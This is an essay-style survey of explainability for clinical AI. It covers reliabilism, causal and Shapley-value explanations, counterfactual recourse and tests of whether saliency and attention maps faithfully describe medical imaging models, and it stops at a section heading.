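Juan Durán wants explanations of AI to have the parts of a scientific explanation, but he does not think a doctor needs one to trust a result. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. The two positions are compatible because a doctor can have good reason to believe that a patient has cancer without understanding why.

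Durán and Jongsma hold this view partly because they doubt that transparency can give doctors grounds to trust a program. If a second program displays what the first one used, as a heatmap or a decision tree, the doctor must now trust the second program. If nobody can follow its workings either, the doctor faces the same problem with it as with the first.

Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The formal definition compares two probabilities:

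P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were right by luck)

Ten correct doses from a system that calculates well are a reason to expect an eleventh, but ten lucky guesses are not. The formula does not set a minimum level of reliability, and it does not tell the doctor which kind of system dose-AI is. For that, Durán and Jongsma turn to four indicators that Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed for computer simulations:

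- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which covers the methods people have used to design, code and run such systems.
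- Expert knowledge: in this case, the judgement of oncologists who evaluate the system and its doses.

Durán and Jongsma add transparency as an indicator that contributes to trust but cannot secure it alone. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they stress that the list is open and has no fixed ranking, and they welcome estimates of a system's uncertainty as an addition. This makes the account adaptable, but it leaves a hospital without guidance when the indicators conflict, for example when dose-AI does well in validation but the oncologists distrust it.

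Knowing that an algorithm is reliable is also not enough to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a preterm baby. Even if all the doctors trust the prediction, some would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first is that a justified belief in a prediction does not by itself justify a particular action.

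A more direct objection is that reliability is measured across a group, while the doctor has to treat one patient. Pierce and colleagues write that accuracy justifies using a system across all patients but cannot show where it goes wrong for a particular one. For example, a system might be right for 950 of 1,000 patients but wrong for 20 of the 40 who have scarred lungs. A doctor seeing one of those 40 would read "95% accurate" on the label, although the system is right for only half of the patients with that condition.

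A reliabilist can answer that the label should separately report accuracy for patients with scarred lungs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue similarly in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that a clinician can compare a patient's age and ethnicity with those of the people in the training data without any explanation of the output. This works only for differences that somebody thought to record. When a patient is unusual in a way that nobody anticipated, an explanation might help if it showed the doctor that the score came from the scar.

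### Does the doctor owe the patient more?

According to the validation view, a clinician may use an opaque system's output once the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. According to the explanation view, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output. The two views conflict only over systems that have passed such tests, so finding faults in badly tested systems doesn't help decide between them.

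The best argument for the explanation view comes from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch imagine an opaque system that recommends removing both breasts of a patient with cancer. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation. Telling her that the system is usually right is a poor answer when she is weighing a longer life against the loss of her breasts.

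Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor has to explain the implications of the treatments, not the algorithm. They argue that a system threatens the patient's autonomy when it offers only one option, and that it should instead give a ranked list of suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. This answers much of the worry, since most of what the patient wants to know concerns the operations, and doctors can find it in trials of surgery. But if the system recommends the larger operation when the guidelines would offer the smaller one, those trials do not explain why. The doctor then has to find out what is different about the patient or tell her that the reason is unknown.

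### Explanations made for a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, still see a role for explanations but reject the idea that a single property makes them good. They define something as explainable to a particular audience to the extent that the audience can be given the information it needs to draw the right inferences for its purpose. They apply this definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover.

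Different people may need different explanations of such a prediction. A family deciding about life support may need to know how often the model has been wrong about patients who later woke up. The neurologist may want to know which features of the brain scan affected the prediction, and a developer may want to know whether it depends on the scanner. No single list of features would serve them all. The framework also exposes disagreements about purposes that would otherwise look like disagreements about explanations. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) have since revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, drawing on research into how people learn to use AI.

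A false explanation could pass this test if the purpose is to get doctors to accept the system, since a neat map over the lungs may persuade them whether or not the network used the lungs. Nyrup and Robinson can partly answer this objection because they emphasise inference, and a false explanation usually leads people to false conclusions. For example, a radiologist who wrongly believes that the network relied on an infiltrate will expect it to find the next one, which it may fail to do.

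However, some false explanations support correct inferences within limits. A doctor who believed that acid was the root cause of stomach ulcers could correctly predict that an acid-lowering drug would relieve the pain, but would have been surprised when the ulcer came back. A pragmatist can consistently say that such an explanation is good enough for relieving the pain but not for curing the ulcer.

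An explanation should still be judged by whether it is true, but its purpose helps determine which truths matter and how precise they have to be. Some purposes also have to be excluded. A vendor may want to sell the system, for example, and a misleading map might serve that purpose very well.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also starts from pragmatist assumptions. Grote names two purposes that opacity can undermine: ensuring that a model works beyond its training data, and enabling clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. Grote compares post-hoc explanations, reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design, and finds the last most promising.

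### Doubts about current methods

Some critics would welcome good explanations but don't think current methods provide them. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that these methods can help people study a system's behaviour in general, but not judge a single prediction. As Cinà and colleagues summarize the argument, users often cannot tell whether the explanation of an individual case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights the kidney, for example, the doctor cannot tell from it whether the network responded to the kidney's shape, the texture of the tissue or something else in the same place.

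Babic and colleagues criticize explanations that come from a simpler model built to imitate the opaque one, as LIME's do. The imitation can't be perfect, since otherwise the simpler model could replace the original. The reasons it provides therefore may not be the actual reasons for the original model's output, and users get what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for.

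Most doctors haven't read the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on the FDA and other experts who have. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust medical AI in the same way. They would have regulators put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let clinicians test how the output changes with different inputs. When they wrote in 2021, though, the FDA had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually without requiring a trial.

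They allow two exceptions. Researchers may use several approximations of a model to generate testable hypotheses, which is close to what Boge and Mosig want. And if a system decides which patients get dialysis when machines are scarce, fairness may require a model designed from the start to be understandable, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Cinà and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but reject the conclusion. They argue that every technology can fail, and that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that significance tests should be abandoned. This is a good argument for training users, but it does little to justify using a method on the ward before anyone knows how often it misleads them.

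Their answer to Ghassemi and colleagues is better. The kidney problem arises because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, but an entry in a health record does. If the explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether it makes sense to rely on them, and may also notice that the system treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. This weakens the objection for health records, but it leaves open whether the system used the glucose value as the explanation indicates.

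Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations and trials can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, developers can discard the model before paying for a trial. Babic and colleagues could agree, since they mainly object to requiring an explanation with every device, and developers can use explanations privately without such a requirement.

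### Today's patients and future ones

Pierce and colleagues propose a compromise that gives accuracy and scientific explanation different roles. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit mostly needs to classify patients correctly, and is justified in using the most accurate system available, even if the theory behind it later turns out to be wrong. Accuracy is usually enough for treating current patients, but helping future patients also requires scientific explanation, because medicine improves by finding out why things happen.

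Their example is acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that often accompanies sepsis. Patients who have both are more likely to die, and an accurate system could identify them even if no one knew why their risk was higher. But suppose someone invented a drug that prevented kidney injury in every patient with sepsis. To predict how many lives it would save, we would need to know how many of those patients die because of the kidney injury and how many die from other effects of sepsis.

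Kidney injury also shows that an accuracy figure can be hard to interpret. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of the condition among prediction models. Most versions of the standard definition left out urine output, the component that best predicts how patients fare. Even systems that include urine output can differ, because the definition depends on body weight, which may be measured, estimated or ideal. A doctor who doesn't know which definition the developers used cannot tell what the system is accurate about, or how to treat a patient when it gives an alert. Pierce and colleagues therefore insist on clear definitions even for today's patient.

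The compromise is weakest when a system moves to a new hospital, because its accuracy was measured on other patients. Pierce and colleagues acknowledge that a system built on associations can stay accurate only while circumstances remain the same, and that a system that relied on the type of X-ray machine could fail elsewhere.

A hospital can check a system's accuracy by running it on local patients for a while before anyone acts on its output. This may be quick for a common condition, but not for a rare one. If a system detects about 90% of cases, the hospital needs roughly 140 confirmed cases to measure that figure to within five percentage points. If 1% of patients have the disease, that means following about 14,000 people.

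Blackman and Veerapen, who reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus, doubt that explanations would help here. They think careful documentation of the training data and development would show whether a system is likely to generalize, and point out that a rational-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. In a case they quote that supports their view, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists in development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting left many images ungradable. Staff could discover this by using the system, but an explanation of how it reached its diagnoses would not have warned them.

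Documentation is harder to rely on for the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, because even their developers at first overlooked the different scanners at Mount Sinai. A hospital that knew the network responded to the scanner could have compared its own machines with Mount Sinai's before the first patient arrived. It would have needed a faithful explanation of the model to know this, but no new theory of pneumonia. Pierce and colleagues can therefore leave the causes of disease to research for future patients, but a hospital adopting the model urgently needs to find out what it relies on to protect current patients.

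## Association, cause and mechanism: which relation an explanation has to get right

A scientifically correct explanation cites a relation that really holds, but that relation can be an association, a causal effect or a mechanism. People who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who don't, which is an association. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, which is a causal effect, so people who quit lower their risk. Chemicals in the smoke damage the DNA of lung cells, which is part of the mechanism, the chain of steps by which the cause produces the effect. An explanation that cites the lighter is right about the association, but taking the lighter away would not treat the cancer.

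Doctors can know that a treatment works without knowing its mechanism, as with lithium, or know part of a mechanism and be wrong about the benefit, as with dopamine for the kidneys. Knowing a mechanism can still help establish a cause. Boge and Mosig give the example of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated but denied that this proved causation. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke, but researchers can study the steps separately, asking whether smoking deposits tar in the lungs and whether the tar causes cancer. Together, the two results give the effect of smoking on cancer only if the whole effect passes through the tar and no hidden cause of cancer also influences how much tar builds up.

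### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

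The rule was true of the records because doctors usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the asthma weight by hand.

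Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the project's data on 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and anyone could read the curves. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients who had not had a particular blood test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy.

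An explanation that listed asthma as lowering this model's score would be faithful to the model and right about the association. It would also be right about one causal effect, since asthma led to intensive care in those hospitals and intensive care prevented deaths. But it would badly mislead a doctor about a patient with asthma who goes home. Caruana's slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), call the original model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, which the model predicts. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

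Correcting the model requires knowledge that is not in the records. Deleting the asthma curve gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as similar patients without it, but Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. An expert can redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the records contain little evidence of how much it should, because doctors sent so few patients with asthma home.

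### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The pneumonia case raises a question at each level.

| Level | Clinical question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than those without? | Hospital records |
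| Intervention | How many pneumonia patients with asthma would die if the hospital sent them all home? | A randomized trial, or records combined with causal assumptions |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient with asthma, who survived in intensive care, have died at home? | A model of how the illness develops, since nobody can observe both outcomes |

Pearl marks an intervention with the word "do". P(death | home) is the death rate among patients whom doctors sent home. P(death | do(home)) is the death rate if the hospital sent everyone home. The two rates differ because doctors mostly send home the patients they expect to recover.

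*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that, for almost every set of causal mechanisms, information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. More data of the same kind does not help. With ten times as many records, the project would have measured the low death rate among patients with asthma more precisely, but it still would not have known what would happen to them at home.

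Researchers can use a structural causal model to answer questions at all three levels. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and chance. The arrows in a causal graph show only which variables directly affect which others. The equations come closest to what a doctor would call a mechanism, but researchers seldom have them for a disease.

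### Kidney injury in sepsis

Pierce and colleagues asked how many lives a drug would save by preventing kidney injury in sepsis, which is a question about an intervention. We can't answer it from the association between kidney injury and death, because the patients whose kidneys fail may simply be those with the worst sepsis.

One way to estimate how many deaths kidney injury causes is to compare patients who develop it with similar patients who don't. *The attributable mortality of new-onset acute kidney injury among critically ill patients* matched 788 intensive care patients who developed kidney injury with 788 who did not. Within 30 days, 25.5% of the patients with kidney injury and 17.4% of those without it had died, a difference of 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 12.1). If the groups differed only in the kidney injury, avoiding it would prevent about eight deaths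 within 30 days for every hundred such patients. About 17 would still die, which is roughly two thirds of the number who died with kidney injury.

These patients were critically ill for many reasons. *Attributable mortality of acute kidney injury among critically ill patients with sepsis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of matching to sepsis patients from 18 Chinese intensive care units. In both studies, matching could balance only recorded characteristics. If the patients with kidney injury were also sicker in ways the records missed, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

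The benefit would also depend on how the drug worked. A drug that restored blood flow to every organ might save more patients than estimated, while one that only increased urine output, like dopamine, might save none. A doctor can therefore have good reason to watch a patient with kidney injury more closely and adjust the doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, without having reason to expect that treating the kidneys will prevent the patient's death.

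### How Shapley values divide a prediction

In a list of Shapley values, "kidney injury: +8 points" does not imply that preventing the injury would remove the eight points, although a reader could easily conclude that it does. This follows from the definition of Shapley values.

Imagine revealing a patient's features one at a time. Before anything is known, the best guess at the model's output is its average. Each new feature moves the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the actual output. How far a feature moves it depends on what is already known, so the Shapley value is the average movement over all possible orders. For n features,

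φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of features revealed before feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The shares always add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

The formula does not include a method for calculating v(S). A model usually can't run with features missing, so the developer has to fill them in, either with values drawn independently of the known features or with values typical of patients who share the known features.

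Suppose a model's output equals feature 1, the amount of protein in the urine, which is a sign of kidney damage. The model ignores feature 2, blood pressure. Both features are standardized and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. This patient has a value of 2 on both, so the output is 2. The average output is 0, so the two features' shares of the difference must add up to 2.

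| Known features | Expected output if absent features are drawn independently | Expected output if they are drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Urine protein | 2 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when blood pressure alone is known. If urine protein is drawn independently, its expected value is the average, 0. If it is drawn from patients with the same blood pressure, its expected value is the correlation times the known value, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. There are two orders to average over, so the independent method gives

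- urine protein: ½[(2 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 2
- blood pressure: ½[(0 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0

and the conditional method gives

- urine protein: ½[(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.6)] = 1.2
- blood pressure: ½[(1.6 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.8

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued over which pair of shares is right. Some object that the conditional method credits a feature the model never uses, and others that the independent method runs the model on combinations of values that no real patient could have. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. The shares of 2 and 0 are true to the model, because blood pressure does not affect its output, while the shares of 1.2 and 0.8 are true to the data, because blood pressure carries information about urine protein.

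Chen and colleagues show the difference with a model that predicts death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. The independent method gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional method gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use, including waist circumference.

Their strongest example for the conditional method comes from cancer biology. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent shares. Researchers choosing genes for laboratory tests would want this, but being "true to the data" here means reflecting its correlations, so the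 method also gives credit to correlated genes that don't affect the response.

The usual names add to the confusion, since researchers call the independent method "interventional" even though it only changes a number that goes into the program and does nothing to the patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists the belief that these values give insight into real-world statistical or causal relationships as a common misinterpretation.

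Now suppose a doctor lowers the patient's blood pressure from 2 to the average, 0. What happens to the model's output depends on why the two features are correlated:

- If high blood pressure causes the protein leak, then 1.6 of this patient's urine protein comes from blood pressure and 0.4 from other causes. The output falls from 2 to 0.4.
- If kidney damage raises the blood pressure, urine protein stays the same, and so does the output.
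- If a third condition, such as diabetes, raises both, the output also stays the same.

All three situations can produce identical data, and so identical Shapley values. The output changes either by 1.6 or not at all, and a doctor can't tell which from shares of 2 and 0 or from shares of 1.2 and 0.8. Even a fall in the output would not show that the patient was better off, because that depends on whether the protein leak causes harm or only reflects it.

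CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub, describes how the mistake could happen on a ward. A system flags a patient for sepsis, and the explanation ranks low blood pressure first. The clinician concludes that sepsis caused the low blood pressure, a plausible conclusion that calls for urgent treatment. But the ranking only identifies what the model used, and the model may have learned a correlation that has nothing to do with sepsis.

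### Changing the prediction without changing the patient

Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation, although their name suggests an answer at Pearl's highest level. "The kidney alert would not have fired if the creatinine had been 1.1 instead of 1.9" is a statement about the alert. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Dialysis also removes it, so it could lower the value to 1.1 and silence the alert without repairing the kidneys.

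König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for COVID-19. A visitor whom the model classifies as infected might learn that the result would have been negative without the cough. The visitor could then take cough drops and be admitted while still infected.

They tested this on simulated people, for whom they knew the true effect of every action. One simulation was modelled on a real COVID-19 screening tool. Wherever the features included effects of the condition, such as symptoms, following ordinary counterfactual explanations changed the prediction but almost never the condition itself. An earlier causal method did no better. It accounted for how changing one feature alters the others, but it still aimed only to change the prediction.

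König and colleagues do not reject ordinary counterfactual explanations. A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model responded to. If a visitor's country of origin raised the score, the explanation should reveal it, even though nobody can act on it. Advice on getting healthier, however, has to be true of the disease.

### Causal versions and what they assume

Researchers have built causal versions of both methods. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) fills in the absent features with the values they would be expected to take if someone set the known features to their values. In the example, if blood pressure causes the protein leak, setting it to 2 gives an expected urine protein of 1.6, and the shares are 1.2 for urine protein and 0.8 for blood pressure. If kidney damage raises the blood pressure, or diabetes raises both, urine protein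 gets 2 and blood pressure gets 0. A variant that always reveals causes before their effects gives blood pressure 1.6 and urine protein 0.4 when blood pressure causes the leak. So even people who agree on the causal graph can disagree about the shares, and only the variant's 1.6 matches what the doctor would achieve by lowering the blood pressure.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses a different error. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both the carbohydrates and diabetes raise the reading. By the paper's formula, a patient with a reading of 135 has a 91% chance of diabetes after eating 50 grams of carbohydrate, but a 7% chance after 80 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values calculated from the data therefore make carbohydrates look protective against diabetes. In a second simulated example,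 a high body mass index appears to protect against diabetes for a similar reason.

Their method treats the other features as if someone had set them, which removes this effect. It gives breakfast a share of zero and shows body mass index raising the risk. This result describes the disease better than a model, because an accurate model has to account for breakfast when interpreting the glucose reading, and a share of zero would be unfaithful to that model.

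Glucose keeps a large share under this method, although lowering a patient's glucose would not cure the diabetes. Another version, do-Shapley, measures how the outcome would change if someone also set the feature in question, and under it glucose's share is zero. Martin and Haufe count this as a drawback, since a high reading is good evidence of diabetes, but zero is the right answer for choosing a treatment. Clinicians mostly diagnose a disease from its effects, so an explanation of a diagnosis can be correct if it cites a sign that the disease produces, but an explanation of a treatment recommendation has to be right about what the treatment would change.

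Recent work has made these calculations more practical. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) train a single model to estimate the effects of all the interventions do-Shapley needs, provided the data and the causal graph together determine those effects. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer the graph from the data by checking which features remain correlated when others are held fixed. With just two correlated features, as in the blood pressure example, this can't reveal which one causes the other.

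For counterfactual explanations, König and colleagues look for the easiest action that gives the person a high probability of being healthy, rather than of getting a different prediction. In the COVID-19 simulation, this means recommending, for example, vaccination instead of cough drops. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, add that when people follow such advice, they change the data later used to retrain the model. They show how to find a model that stays the same after retraining, and that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game it. Their experiments concern credit, where people can change their circumstances more easily than patients can change most features of a disease.

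All these methods need a causal graph that is at least approximately right, and most assume that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. Avasarala and colleagues also exclude loops, which are common in medicine. For example, obesity can cause sleep apnoea, which can contribute to obesity. Martin and Haufe add that each feature must have a fixed meaning, which rules out the pixels of an X-ray.

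Karimi (2026), in *Position*, calls explainable AI "causality in disguise" and argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for correct explanations. Its necessity follows almost directly from his definition, which counts an answer as accurate only if it matches the true causal model. For questions about a disease, that model is hard to obtain because researchers have to piece it together from trials, experiments and incomplete records.

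In the pneumonia data, the 46 features that Caruana and colleagues used covered each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and X-ray, but not treatment in hospital. A causal graph of those features could correctly include an arrow from asthma to survival. But without intensive care in the graph, a causal method could report that asthma protects patients with pneumonia, and a doctor would have no warning that the protection ends when the patient goes home.

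## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

A hospital that wants to know what a classifier relies on needs a faithful explanation, but a radiologist can compare a saliency map only with the film, not with the network's calculation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem using an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture. The filter involves no trained model, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some common explanation methods.

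Doctors may not suspect this. In the brain tumour study by Jin and colleagues, they tended to assume the maps were completely faithful, so they accepted or rejected the model's suggestion depending on whether the map looked sensible. People also can't see some of the information available to a network. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts see no sign of it.

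Researchers therefore test the map by hiding parts of the image, scrambling the model's parameters, or building a model with a known flaw and checking whether the map shows the flaw.

### Hiding what the map marks

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. In a deletion test, a researcher hides the 5% of the image that a saliency map marks as most important and records the network's new probability. They then hide the next 5%, and so on until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, so the area under the probability curve should be small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a faithful map should give a large area. Both tests need a comparison with a random order, because hiding enough of any image changes the network's answer.

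Jin and colleagues ran a deletion test on 16 heatmap methods, using a network that graded brain tumours from MRI scans. They measured each method's advantage over hiding parts of the scan at random, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no advantage. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, with LIME the highest, and they considered these scores low.

One weakness of this test is that the network was trained on whole X-rays, so its output may change because of the black square itself instead of the loss of what was underneath. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined this problem with a network that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They hid regions by making them black, white or as dark as the darkest point in the scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves a region out of the network's calculations but works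 only with transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches.

Hiding regions at random with black patches gave an area of 0.355, and the explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so none was clearly better than chance. Random hiding with attention masking gave 0.512, while the two best methods scored 0.336. The black patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they fell, so good and bad maps scored about the same.

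Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the methods changed with how parts of the scan were hidden. The evidence for a change at the top is weaker, because the two leading methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, swapped places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. Grad-CAM is a widely used method that draws a coarse map from one of a network's late layers. The network was also right for only 57% of the test scans, although a map can describe a poor network faithfully.

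A deletion test can also miss a region that matters if another region carries the same information. Zech and colleagues found that almost any
 region of an NIH film, for most regions tested, was enough on its own to identify the hospital. Covering the metal token on such a film might barely change a score that depended on the hospital, and the test would wrongly classify a map highlighting the token as unfaithful.

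Realistic edits avoid the black squares. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that modifies chest X-rays to expose shortcuts. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024), Kaczmarzyk, Koo and Saltz altered regions of tissue in microscope slides. They found limitations in models for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes that neither standard performance figures nor attention maps had revealed. Researchers have to make sure that such edits change nothing else in the image.

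### What changes a vision-language model's answer

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A common explanation of the answer is an attention map, which shows how much weight the model gave to each part of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked such maps on chest X-rays. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time and recorded how much the answer changed. This produced a second map, showing which parts of the image the answer depended on, to compare with the attention map.

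For three versions of MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, the average correlation between the two maps was between −0.17 and −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On a second set of X-rays, it was slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The attention maps were therefore close to useless for finding what changed the answer, though they did not consistently highlight the areas that mattered least. Filling the squares in other ways did not produce a positive correlation either.

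Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text of the question, so it hardly used the image, and there was almost nothing for a map to describe.

Hiding regions can also test a model without a map. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the area radiologists had marked and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. For CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, covering the marked area had a much larger effect than covering a random area on one dataset, but no larger effect on another. A hospital therefore could not assume from the first result that the model would use the right region on the hospital's own films.

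### Scrambling the model

A map that describes a model should change when the model does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to design two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, working backwards from the output layer and redrawing the map after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of those labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

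The images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The two methods that passed were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation and a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, failed the first test because their maps stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random. Sun and colleagues later used planted signals and found the same weakness in Guided Backpropagation.

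Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge the results. One method, Integrated Gradients, multiplies its measurements by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map. After Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, the map still showed the shape of a bird. But which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it had changed so much that the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

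A method that fails these tests can't help anyone find flaws in a model. Passing them proves much less, because a map that depended arbitrarily on the weights would also change when the weights changed. The bird example shows that the result can also depend on how the researcher measures similarity.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know in advance what a good map should show, which nobody knows with real hospital data. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to sort hand X-rays by bone age. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays that it had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty group, and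 as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score (1 means identical). For the network that relied on the tag, four methods had average scores from 0.65 to 0.81. For a network that ignored it, the same methods had average scores from 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily have rejected a sound network. When the planted signal was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably.

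Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the flawed classifiers with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among those who knew what to look for, only the people shown how much the model depended on named concepts, including the planted one, clearly rejected them, while those shown heatmaps did not. The participants weren't clinicians, but clinicians are also unlikely to know about a shortcut in advance.

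Planted tags are easier to find than many real shortcuts. The differences between NIH and Mount Sinai films were spread across most of the image, so they were more like the blurred background than the tag. A method that finds a planted tag may therefore still fail to show that a model relies on which scanner took the film.

Jin and colleagues planted the right evidence instead of a shortcut. They generated artificial brain tumours, using round ones to represent low grades and irregular ones to represent high grades. The shape always matched the grade on the contrast-enhanced MRI scan, matched it 70% of the time on a second kind of scan, and carried no information on the remaining two. They confirmed that the trained network followed the contrast-enhanced scan. A map that put all its weight for that scan inside the tumour would have scored 1, but the best of the 16 methods averaged 0.49 and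 the worst 0.02.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, though both fail the scrambling test. Perhaps they did well because they tend to trace edges, and the planted evidence was a tumour's shape. LIME, which did best on the deletion test with real scans, scored 0.05. The two experiments used different networks and images, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who relies on one test could choose a method that is among the worst on another.

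### Overlap with an expert's outline

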